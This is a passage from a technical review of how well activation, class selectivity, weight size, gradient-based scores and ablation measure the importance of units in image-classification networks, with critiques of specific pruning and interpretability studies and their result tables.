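|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.71 | 19 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 | undefined |
| 1 | −1.1 | −0.89 | −21 |

AES measures how specific the damage is to one class, regardless of how large the damage is. With a thousand test images per class, a removal that affects only two images, both in one class, lowers accuracy on that class by 0.2 points and scores 1. A removal that lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class and 10 on each of the others scores 0.33, although it does 550 times as much damage overall. Similarly, neuron 12 in the 2019 network would score only about 0.4 because its removal affected so many digits, even though that removal was by far the most harmful of the five.

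This weakness matters most when removing a single unit has little effect. If a removal changes the network's answer for only a handful of images, those images may all belong to the same class by chance, which would give the unit a high AES. An experimenter could check for this by calculating the profile separately on each half of the test images.

The last three rows of the table show another problem. When a removal hurts one class and helps the others, the losses and gains can cancel in the denominator. If the denominator is exactly zero, the formula is undefined, and Meyes and colleagues set AES to 0. Near zero, a small change in the denominator can switch AES from a large positive value to a large negative one. Class selectivity does not have this problem because activations after ReLU are never negative.

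Such extreme values are probably rare, since they require a removal that helps most classes, but one would be enough to distort a whole map. Meyes and colleagues turn AES into colour by dividing positive values by the largest positive value, and they treat negative values the same way. If one unit scored 19, a unit with a score of 1 would have a colour strength of about 0.05 and look almost grey.

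They also don't say whether a loss counts as a positive or a negative change. If it counts as negative, the "highest" change belongs to the class damaged least, and the removal in the first row scores −1 instead of 1. The colours are therefore hard to interpret without the underlying damage profiles.

### Three colourings of the same map

The main comparison in the 2020 study uses the Fashion-MNIST network. Meyes and colleagues coloured the UMAP map, which has one point per neuron, by activation, class selectivity and AES, once for trousers and once for pullovers. The three colourings highlighted different clusters.

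More than twice as many neurons were most selective for trousers as for pullovers. The difference was even larger for ablation, where almost three times as many neurons had their most selective effect on trousers as on pullovers. All of the removals in the trousers group reduced accuracy on trousers, but a couple in the pullovers group increased accuracy on pullovers. Meyes and colleagues conclude from the mismatch between the colourings that no single measure is enough.

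Part of the mismatch arises because the map arranges the points by activation and uses AES only to colour them. Units whose removal does similar damage will therefore form a visible cluster only if they also respond to the same images. A large group of such units could exist in the network but appear on the map as scattered dots.

The activation and AES colourings also differ within feature maps. Every neuron in a map gets the same AES, but activations vary with position, since part of the map may lie over the trousers and part over the empty background. The colours would therefore differ even if both measures picked out the same filters.

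Each first-layer filter fills 196 places on the map, so the large difference between trousers and pullovers could come from a few filters whose removal happened to reduce accuracy slightly more on trousers.

A more direct comparison would use one value per unit for each measure and calculate how well the measures agree. Barrett and colleagues report a statistically significant but weak correlation, about −0.22, between a unit's class selectivity and the largest accuracy drop for any class from removing it. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, and many others were unimportant.

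Lange and colleagues also calculated the overlap between "upstream" and "downstream" groups and found little. They trained 270 networks on MNIST, kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy, and calculated how well each of eight groupings of a layer predicts the others.

This supports the view that response and effect are different properties. However, the two kinds of grouping already differed in untrained networks, and training slightly reduced the difference, so the networks did not acquire it by learning the task. The downstream measures also describe the effect of very small changes in activation, which may differ from the effect of removing a neuron completely.

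### Whether any single measure could be enough

The most obvious weakness in Meyes and colleagues' argument is that they compared the colourings by eye. UMAP was a reasonable choice, since *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that previous research found UMAP and t-SNE to be the most suitable methods for identifying clusters. But *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) warns against taking findings from UMAP at face value and recommends confirming them by experiment. A cluster of neurons could be tested by removing the whole cluster and measuring the damage.

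Another weakness is that Meyes and colleagues trained only one network on each dataset. Their earlier work gives a reason to doubt that a second network would give the same results. In 2019, they trained 20 more copies of the small MNIST network from different random starting weights. In each copy, they removed the 20 neurons of the first hidden layer one at a time and calculated how much the damage to each digit varied from neuron to neuron. A large variation means that the digit depends on a few particular neurons. On average, the damage varied much more for 1 and 4 than for 2, but individual networks often departed from this pattern. Meyes and colleagues described the selectivity for the ten classes as "rather unique to each network".

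In an interview on the website of the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, Meyes later said that his work could show which parts of a network are responsible for recognising individual handwritten digits. The results from the 20 copies suggest that such a description holds for one trained network and may not apply to another.

In the 2020 study, Meyes and colleagues calculated three correlations between properties of the ten classes for each of their three networks. In the table, "separation" is the share of same-class images among a test image's six nearest neighbours on a UMAP map. The p-values are in brackets.

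| Properties compared | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the intact network, and change in accuracy after ablation | 0.26 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.48 (0.16) |
| Number of neurons selective for the class, and separation | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.61 (0.06) |
| Number of units whose removal affects the class most selectively, and separation | −0.31 (0.38) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.68 (0.03) |

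Only one of the nine correlations has a p-value below 0.05. If none of these properties were related and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one such result. The other eight don't show that the properties are unrelated, because with only ten classes, even a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance only about three times in ten. Meyes and colleagues also point out that the small number of classes limits the tests. The correlations compare classes with each other, so they provide little evidence about which measure best shows a unit's importance.

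The reasoning also has a gap. If three measures disagree, they can't all be complete accounts of a unit's importance, but one of them still could be. To show that none is enough, Meyes and colleagues would need an independent standard of importance that each measure fails to match. They have no such standard, since they use ablation both as one of the three measures and as the test of what a unit contributes. Their comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that activation, selectivity and the effect of removal are not interchangeable.

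They partly acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, where they note that removing single units cannot show whether a unit is important by itself or belongs to an important path through the network. They leave the search for such paths to future work, but don't mention that they never removed any of the groups they had found. Two units with the same damage profile may lie on the same path, so that removing both does no more harm than removing either. They may instead contribute separately, so that the damage adds up, or partly substitute for each other, in which case removing both does far more harm than the two profiles suggest.

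In 2019, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of filters from VGG-19, a large ImageNet network. They grouped filters by how similar their weights were, not by their activations or damage profiles. For each filter, they removed it along with the filters most similar to it, up to a quarter of the layer, and averaged the damage over all such groups. They did not compare these groups with random groups of the same size, so the results show how much each layer matters, but not whether removing similar filters does more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

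## Strong activation and large weights as signs of importance

Measuring the damage from ablating each feature map separately is slow. VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, so an experimenter has to run the whole set of test images 4,224 times. Engineers who prune networks need a quicker method, so they usually estimate a unit's importance from numbers they already have, such as the size of its activations or weights.

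If a unit outputs zero for every image, deleting it can't change the network's answers, because each neuron in the next layer multiplies that zero by a weight and adds the result to a sum. A unit that outputs 0.01 adds very little unless its outgoing weights are unusually large. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, call it reasonable to assume that a feature detector with small outputs is unimportant for the task. Small weights also suggest that a unit is unimportant, because they produce small sums. Training also often includes a penalty on large weights, which shrinks any weight that does little to reduce the network's errors.

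Pruning methods still rely on these ideas. *AgenticPruner* (2026) describes ranking filters by total weight, on the assumption that smaller weights contribute less to the output. *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning* (2026) says that simple scores of this kind succeed at moderate levels of pruning, but that a filter's weights may not reflect how it interacts with the images it receives. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) notes that researchers have no widely accepted rule for choosing a score, and proposes an algorithm that picks from several.

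### Why size can mislead

Doubts about whether the size of weights shows their importance are almost as old as pruning. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Mozer, who remarked in 1988 that the size of weights merely reflects the statistics of importance, and to LeCun and colleagues in 1990.

In the first, an experimenter multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1. ReLU passes the change straight through, because for any positive number *c*

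max(0, c · z) = c · max(0, z).

The unit's activation is now ten times larger on every image, but the next layer multiplies it by weights that are ten times smaller. If the unit used to output 0.3, 0 and 2 on three images, with an outgoing weight of 0.5, it contributed 0.15, 0 and 1. It now outputs 3, 0 and 20 with an outgoing weight of 0.05, so its contributions are the same. The network's outputs are therefore unchanged, and so is the effect of removing the unit. By choosing *c*, the experimenter can move any unit that ever activates to the top or bottom of its layer's ranking without changing what the network does.

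This proves that a large activation is not the same thing as importance, but the two may still be related in practice. Training with a penalty on squared weights favours one of the equivalent versions. If the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to *W* and those of its outgoing weights add up to *V*, rescaling by *c* changes the penalty to c²W + V/c², which is lowest when the two terms are equal. Such training therefore tends not to produce units with large activations and tiny outgoing weights, although they are possible.

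The second example is a unit that outputs 5 for every image. It would rank high by mean activation, but it carries no information about the input image. A neuron in the next layer with weight *v* on this unit always receives 5*v* from it. An experimenter could add 5*v* to each such neuron's bias and delete the unit without changing the network's outputs.

Zero ablation of this unit subtracts 5v from every sum without correcting the bias, which could do a lot of damage. Mean ablation does no damage, because it replaces 5 with 5. A score that rates the constant unit as important therefore overstates the information the unit carries, but it could still correctly predict the damage from setting the unit to zero.

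The standard deviation of the activation handles the second example correctly, since a constant has a standard deviation of zero. It fails on the first, because rescaling also makes the standard deviation ten times larger.

### What batch normalisation changes

Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation between the filter and ReLU. For each feature map, it turns the filter's sum *z* into

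y = γ · (z − m) / s + β,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the map's sums. The scale γ and the shift β are further constants that the network learns in training.

If an experimenter multiplies the filter's weights and bias by 10, then *z*, *m* and *s* all grow tenfold and *y* stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The outgoing weights no longer have to shrink to compensate. This strengthens the argument against weight size, because the size of the incoming weights has almost no effect on the activation. Rescaling can still change the activation, but only through γ and β. For example, multiplying both by 10 and the outgoing weights by 0.1 leaves the network's answers unchanged.

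Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tried this kind of rescaling on three trained networks. They changed the size of the filters and adjusted the batch normalisation to match, so that the networks gave the same answer on 99.92% of images. They then compared the old and new rankings of feature maps using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value of τ was only 0.142 for rankings by the size of the filter weights and 0.260 for rankings by the variance of the filter's raw output. It was 1.000 when they accounted for batch normalisation, either by multiplying its scaling into the weights or by measuring the variance after it.

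Some pruning methods use γ as the score. *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025) describes one that adds a penalty on γ during training, which pushes unneeded scales towards zero. This score correctly marks constant units as uninformative. For example, if γ is 0 and β is 5, the map outputs 5 everywhere, but its score is 0. However, the remaining form of rescaling can still distort the score.

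### Scores based on activations and gradients

One alternative to mean activation is the share of zeros, the percentage of a unit's outputs that are exactly zero after ReLU. Units with a higher share are rated less important. Rescaling a unit's outputs doesn't change the share, because zeros stay zero. However, a unit with a constant positive output never outputs zero, so it gets the best possible rating. A unit that responds to only one class out of 1,000 outputs zero on about 99.9% of images and gets one of the worst ratings, even if the network can't recognise that class without it.

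The Taylor score directly estimates the damage as the change in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The loss is high when the network gives the right class a low probability, so it can change even when the network's answer doesn't. For each image, backpropagation (the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the weights) also provides the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to an activation *a*. This is the rate at which the loss would rise if *a* increased slightly. If that rate stayed constant, reducing *a* to zero would change the loss by −g · a. For example, with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, the estimated increase in the loss from removal is 0.6.

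A feature map has many positions, so Molchanov and colleagues average over all *M* of them before taking the absolute value:

score = | (1/M) · Σ g(i, j) · a(i, j) |.

They calculate this for each image and average the results. The gradients come from an ordinary training step, so the method needs no separate test for each unit. *FedASAP* (2026), a method for shrinking networks that outline lesions in brain scans, still uses the product of activation and gradient to select candidate filters for removal.

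The Taylor score passes the rescaling test. If the activation grows tenfold and the outgoing weights shrink to a tenth, the gradient also shrinks to a tenth, so the product of activation and gradient stays the same.

The constant unit is harder for the score to handle. By the end of training, the unit's gradients average about zero over the training images, because otherwise training could have lowered the loss further by shifting the biases in the next layer. But the score uses absolute values, so positive and negative gradients on different images don't cancel, and the unit can still get a high score. The score estimates the effect of setting the unit to zero and, like that test, doesn't show whether the unit carries any information.

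The straight line is also only an approximation. When the network gives the right answer a probability close to one, the gradient is close to zero, even though removing a unit completely might still change the answer.

### How well the scores predict damage

In the newest comparison, Safaai and colleagues trained five copies each of ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100. They removed between 10% and 95% of the feature maps according to each score, retrained the networks briefly, and compared the methods at equal reductions in computation. The table summarizes the accuracy kept over the whole range of pruning (higher is better). The "output variation" score is based on how much a filter's raw output varies across images and positions.

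| Network | Weight size | Taylor | Output variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.454 | 0.402 | 0.713 |
| VGG-16 | 0.706 | 0.600 | 0.592 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.420 | 0.442 | 0.564 |

The best score depended on the network. Output variation did far better than the other scores in two networks but did worst in VGG-16, where plain weight size did best. The Taylor score did better than weight size only in MobileNetV2.

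Output variation's success is surprising given the rescaling test, because Safaai and colleagues measured it before batch normalisation, where rescaling can scramble the ranking. Ordinary training evidently scrambles the ranking less than deliberate rescaling can. But the maps that varied most were not the ones most closely related to the task. Safaai and colleagues measured how well each map's average activation tracked the network's margin, the amount by which the output for the right class exceeds the highest output for a wrong one. The rank correlation between this measure and output variation averaged 0.012 across the trained networks. Before training, it was about 0.7 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

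In earlier tests, the Taylor score looked much better. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared it with the measured effect of removing single filters from ResNets and DenseNets trained on ImageNet, and found a rank correlation above 0.93. Their version multiplies weights instead of activations by their gradients. For a map with batch normalisation, the score is

(γ · ∂E/∂γ + β · ∂E/∂β)²,

where *E* is the loss and the fractions are its gradients with respect to γ and β. They average the gradients over a batch of images before squaring, so for a constant unit the positive and negative gradients should largely cancel.

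The 2016 study covers more of the simple scores. Molchanov and colleagues took AlexNet and VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further to recognise 200 species of bird or 102 kinds of flower. They then removed each feature map separately, ranked the maps by the absolute change in the loss, and compared this ranking with the ranking from each score. The table gives the rank correlations within layers, where a random ranking would have a correlation of about 0.

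| Network and images | Weight size | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Share of zeros | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 |

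On birds and flowers, mean activation was a fair guide to the damage from removing a filter, and weight size was a poor one. On ImageNet, weight size was the better guide, and the share of zeros was no better than a random ranking. The change of task may explain part of this difference. A filter that helped to recognise lorries on ImageNet could keep its large weights after further training on flowers, even though it would seldom respond to a flower. Its weights would then hide the loss of usefulness that its low activation revealed. This doesn't explain why activation did so badly on ImageNet itself.

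Barrett and colleagues cite this study when they describe the summed absolute weights of a feature map as one of the best signals of its importance. The table does not bear them out. Weight size, which the study measures by squared weights, came last in four of the five cases. (Zhou and colleagues tested summed absolute weights as well, alongside class selectivity.)

Comparisons between layers are even less reliable. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the feature maps of a network together, the Taylor score's correlation with measured damage was only between 0.02 and 0.37. After they rescaled the scores layer by layer, the correlation rose to between 0.55 and 0.78.

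The advantage over random pruning also depends on how the amount of pruning is measured. In AlexNet on ImageNet, with 100 training steps after each removal, pruning by Taylor score kept accuracy 1 to 10 points higher than random pruning for the same number of feature maps removed, but only 0 to 4 points higher for the same savings in computation. Increasing the training steps to 1,000 improved both methods significantly, so retraining can make up for a poor choice of units.

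The weak results for the Taylor score in 2026 don't necessarily contradict the strong ones in 2016 and 2019. The earlier correlations are for removing one map at a time, which is the effect the score estimates. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned networks, they removed one map per step in 2016 and about 2% of the filters per step in 2019, and updated the scores as they went. Safaai and colleagues calculated their scores on the intact network and used them to remove up to 95% of its maps. A score can accurately predict the effect of removing one map from an intact network but be a poor guide to which maps to remove after many are gone. Safaai and colleagues also caution that their rankings depend on the amount of retraining and on how the scores are scaled between layers.

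### Large weights, one connection at a time

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the link between weight size and importance for single weights instead of whole units. They ranked each network's weights, excluding biases, by absolute value and divided the ranking into tenths. The networks were LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the images came from CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 60,000 photographs in 100 classes.

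First, they set each weight to zero on its own and ranked the weights again by the effect on accuracy. Only slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth by absolute value were also in the top tenth by effect, and this was the highest overlap for any tenth on either image set. It was about two and a half times the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. On a third set of images, charts of futures prices, the overlap in the top tenth was 42%.

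Noise would lower the overlap even if weight size were a good guide to importance. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and cutting one connection hardly affects its accuracy. The study's CIFAR-10 test set has 6,000 images, so accuracy can only change in steps of about 0.017 percentage points. Huge numbers of weights must have tied or differed by only an image or two, so their order is close to random. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is noisier for the ResNets and most reliable for small networks such as LeNet-5. They don't name the network behind their main overlap figures, so it is hard to judge how much noise those figures contain.

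Their formula for the overlap also contains a mistake. Its values for the ten tenths must average 100%, but the ten figures for the price charts average 12.9%. The researchers must have calculated something else, probably the share of each tenth that falls in the same tenth in both rankings. The two definitions agree for the top tenth, so the main result stands.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed a tenth of the weights at once, either by adding or subtracting a fixed amount or by multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor. Each cell in the table shows the loss of accuracy for the top tenth, then for a random tenth.

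| Network and images | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.18 / 6.33 | 38.39 / 7.41 | 74.38 / 5.08 | 79.33 / 3.33 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.86 / 10.66 | 15.69 / 2.36 | 62.99 / 3.41 | 72.36 / 2.52 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.75 / 7.55 | 39.45 / 4.88 | 66.63 / 3.35 | 71.94 / 3.93 |
| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.21 / 4.25 | 40.36 / 4.52 | 63.96 / 4.64 | 55.60 / 4.52 |

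Chen and colleagues give these losses in percentage points, but the ResNet-18 network was only about 40% accurate on Mini-ImageNet, so it could not have lost 72.36 points. The numbers are more plausibly percentages of the original accuracy.

In either unit, disturbing the largest weights did far more harm than disturbing random ones. But multiplying or dividing changes large weights by larger amounts, so the gap in those columns is partly due to the design of the test. Chen and colleagues consider addition and subtraction the fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still wide.

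The pattern is unclear lower down the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the harm from adding a fixed amount to ResNet-18's weights fell steadily from 14.70 in the second tenth to 1.27 in the last. On Mini-ImageNet, subtraction did more harm in the seventh, eighth and ninth tenths than in the first, but all three values are exactly 21.37, which looks more like an error than a measurement. The experiment disturbs each tenth as a whole, so it can't establish the abstract's claim that about a third of the top tenth have minimal impact.

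### Lasting damage from removing large weights

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training images. The networks recovered from the loss of any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without it, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of random guessing, and stayed there. LeNet-5 also lost a lot of accuracy but remained above that level.

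The abstract gives a much smaller drop, to 10% to 20% below the baseline after the top tenth is removed. That can't describe the ResNets on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy started at roughly 80% and fell by about 70 points.

Chen and colleagues then divided the top tenth into narrower bands and removed one band at a time. In the ResNets, the lasting damage came from removing a band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of any other band. This undercuts the claim that the top tenth as a whole is irreplaceable, since the damage from removing all of it may have come from losing that one band. But the other bands could still be necessary together, even if the network can do without any one of them. Chen and colleagues don't report the test that would settle this, which is to remove the top tenth except for the band around the top 0.1%.

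They suggest that the networks may have failed to recover because removing so many large weights left them with too little capacity. This explanation fits poorly with their result for the narrow band, which contains about a hundredth as many weights as the top tenth. An experiment on another network, VGG-19, also counts against it. In 2019, Meyes and colleagues removed random filters from one of VGG-19's two most sensitive layers, a quarter of the layer at a time, and retrained the network after each removal. Even with about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the network came within four percentage points of its original top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

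Batch normalisation could explain the result better. The scales γ usually start at 1, and most filter weights are much smaller, so a ranking that included the scales would place them near the top. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, or about 0.11%. With every scale fixed at zero, each feature map would output the same values for all images, and retraining could not help. Removing only some of the scales would still fix whole maps at zero or another constant value. LeNet-5, the one network that stayed above chance, has no batch normalisation in its standard form. Chen and colleagues' formula lists only the weights inside filters, so they may have left the scales out, in which case this explanation fails. If they included them, the lasting damage came from disabling whole units rather than from cutting especially important connections.

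Chen and colleagues report no significance tests or estimates of how much their results vary between runs, and they advise readers to treat the size of the effects as indicative.

### How much the weights changed in training

Meyes and colleagues looked at how much a neuron's weights changed in training instead of how large they were. The four dispensable neurons in their small MNIST network had barely changed. To see whether this was a general pattern, they compared each neuron's incoming weights before and after training with the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than in the other. A low p-value means the two sets are unlikely to come from the same distribution.

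Removing the neurons with the lowest p-values tended to do the most damage. The pattern held in the first hidden layer of this network and across the 400 neurons in the same layer of the 20 further copies. Within those copies, the correlations were in the same direction, with two exceptions. Meyes and colleagues propose using the change in a neuron's weights to decide whether to prune it, which would avoid the need to test each removal.

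The starting weights give the measure a reference point that the size of the weights alone lacks. But the Mann–Whitney test can miss large changes. If training made half of a neuron's weights strongly positive and the other half strongly negative, neither the starting nor the trained weights would tend to be higher, and the p-value could stay high. Meyes and colleagues also did not compare their measure with the size of the final weights. All the neurons began with weights from the same distribution, so those that changed most may have ended up with the largest weights. The finding may not carry over from these small networks to the filters of a convolutional network, especially one with batch normalisation.

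## Class selectivity and the damage done by removal

A unit that responds to trousers and hardly anything else looks like a trouser detector, so we might expect the network to need it. Class selectivity measures this preference. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, observe that researchers often present the selectivity of single units as an explanation of what a network is doing. Experimenters can test whether selectivity is also a sign of importance by removing selective and unselective units and comparing the damage.

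### The class selectivity index

To calculate a unit's selectivity, the experimenter averages its activation over the test images of each class. If μmax is the highest of these class averages and μelse is the average for all the other classes,

selectivity = (μmax − μelse) / (μmax + μelse).

Morcos and colleagues adapted this index from neuroscience, and Meyes and colleagues use the same formula. The index is 0 if the average response is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. A unit that never activates would give 0/0, which Morcos and colleagues count as 0.

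Rescaling doesn't affect the index. If a unit's activations grow tenfold, both averages do too, and the ratio stays the same.

Adding a constant to a unit's output, however, changes its selectivity a lot. A unit that averages 1 on its preferred class and 0 on the others has a selectivity of 1. If the unit output 5 more on every image, the averages would be 6 and 5, and its selectivity would be 1/11, or about 0.09. The next layer's biases can cancel the constant, so two networks can give identical answers even though one contains a perfectly selective unit and the other an almost unselective one.

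Zero ablation removes the part of a unit's activation that is the same for every input, as well as the part that varies. A unit with a large constant part can therefore have low class selectivity, and setting it to zero can do a lot of damage, even if it carries little information.

The usual measure of information is mutual information, the amount by which a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about an image's class. A unit carries one bit if its activation always rules out half of the equally likely classes. The table compares the two measures for invented units in a network with ten classes and 1,000 test images of each.

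| Unit | Selectivity | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 for one class and 0 for the others | 1 | 0.47 |
| Outputs 6 for one class and 5 for the others | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Outputs 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five | 0.38 | 1 |
| Outputs 1 for a single image and 0 for all the rest | 1 | 0.0003 |

The unit that separates five classes from the other five carries more than twice as much information as the perfectly selective unit, but its selectivity is only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the measure and note that a unit with a little information about every class would also have low selectivity.

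The last row shows the opposite error. A unit that is active on only one image gets the highest possible selectivity score, although removing it can change the network's answer on at most that image. If a network contains many such units, selectivity will poorly predict the damage from removal, even if the network's more active selective units are important.

Scores also depend on the number of classes. A unit that responds to only two classes, and equally to both, has a selectivity of 0.8 with ten classes and 0.998 with 1,000. A unit that scores 0.8 on ImageNet is therefore much less specialised than one that scores 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

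### Selectivity and overall damage

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues compared units' class selectivity with the damage done by removing them in three networks: a fully connected network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and the 50-layer convolutional network ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They clamped each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the loss on the test images changed.

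In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective neurons did almost no damage. If the figure comes from a single network with 256 hidden neurons, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 13% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

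The index can overlook units with information about several classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information. This measure also generally predicted damage poorly, though the results were a little less consistent, with some sign of a relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The choice of index therefore can't fully explain the weak results.

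They also argue indirectly, citing pruning research in which the sum of a filter's absolute weights predicted the damage from removing it. If selectivity predicted damage too, they reason, it should correlate with this sum. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

This argument is weaker than the removal tests, because two good predictors of the same quantity need not be correlated with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.5 with damage, the correlation between them could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, so the size of a filter's weights has almost no effect on its activation.

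Morcos and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, and found that it made the feature maps much less selective but increased their mutual information with the class. They take this as a sign that batch normalisation makes units less likely to specialise in one class.

The shift β may provide a simpler explanation. If β is high enough to keep a map active on most images, it raises the average response to every class, which lowers the index. It also preserves differences between images that ReLU would otherwise have erased by setting negative values to zero, so the map carries more information. Some of the fall in selectivity could therefore come from adding a similar amount to every response, as in the change from 1 and 0 to 6 and 5, rather than from a loss of specialised units.

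According to Leavitt and Morcos, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* confirmed this finding in 2018 for the removal of single neurons, but its tests of removing many neurons at once suggested the opposite.

### Depth as a confounder

The figure of −0.428 comes from pooling feature maps across all layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and the layers differ in both selectivity and the damage done by removal. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth, while the damage from removing a unit falls. These two trends alone could produce a negative correlation.

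Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them does 1.0 and 1.2 points of damage. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.5 and 0.6, and removing them does 0.2 and 0.4 points of damage. In each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but the rank correlation between selectivity and damage across all four units is −0.6.

Removing a feature map does less damage in deeper layers, probably in part because those layers are wider. The first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network have 64 feature maps each, and the last three have 512 each. Removing one map takes away 1.6% of an early layer but 0.2% of a late one. An early map also feeds into every layer after it, so errors there can spread through more layers.

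To check for an effect of depth, Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Depth cannot explain a negative correlation within an early layer, because all the units in a layer are at the same depth. But it can still make the correlation pooled across layers a misleading estimate of how selectivity and damage are related among comparable units.

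A likely reason for the negative relationship in early layers is that the most useful filters there detect edges and colours that occur in every class. A filter for vertical edges responds to lorries, horses and ships, so its class selectivity is low, but much of the network may depend on it. A filter that responds to a rare colour might be more selective and less useful.

Zero ablation could also contribute, if unselective early maps have large constant parts. But Morcos and colleagues saw more damage from mean ablation, which suggests that zero was closer to the usual output of most maps.

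### Damage to the most affected class

Later in 2018, Zhou and colleagues replied to Morcos and colleagues that overall performance is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one feature map at a time and recorded how much each removal hurt performance on every class.

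In the three plotted layers of the Places AlexNet, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. But in the last convolutional layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, and the largest loss was 50 points. The unit that responds to beds follows this pattern, since its removal mainly lowered accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms.

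The classes most damaged by removing a unit usually matched the images that activated it most. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered performance on the waterfall class by 50 points and also harmed the fountain and hot spring classes. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background mainly damaged the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. These are different kinds of object, but they often have lettering on a pale surface, so the unit seems to have detected a visual feature rather than a class.

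Zhou and colleagues then asked which properties of a unit predict the damage. Besides class selectivity and the summed absolute weights, they tested two others:

- class correlation, the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability that the network assigns to a class;
- concept alignment, the overlap between the image regions where the unit is active and the regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as "bed" or "wheel".

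They measure concept alignment by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover together. For each unit, they use the best match among 1,198 concepts.

Their charts show a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so a positive correlation between selectivity and the overall change in accuracy means that the more selective units did less damage. The table instead gives the damage for AlexNet on Places.

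| Units with a higher value of | Overall damage | Largest damage to any class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Smaller | Larger (strong relationship) |
| Class correlation | Smaller | Larger (strong relationship) |
| Concept alignment | Smaller | Larger (weaker relationship) |
| Summed absolute weights | Larger | Larger |

Removing more selective units tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected class. Only the size of the weights was positively related to both kinds of damage.

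Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship between selectivity and the largest class damage as "strong". But if the correlation is only −0.22, as Barrett and colleagues report (with losses again as negative numbers), a unit's rank by selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in its rank by largest class damage.

That the summed weights work well is consistent with Molchanov and colleagues' result for AlexNet on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet has no batch normalisation, and the summed weights could easily do worse in a network that has it.

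### Which class suffers most

Leavitt and Morcos point out that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the class damaged by removing a unit was not always the one the unit preferred, though a selective unit might be expected to matter most for its preferred class. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict the most damaged class, and their attempt gives some idea of how closely selectivity and damage are connected.

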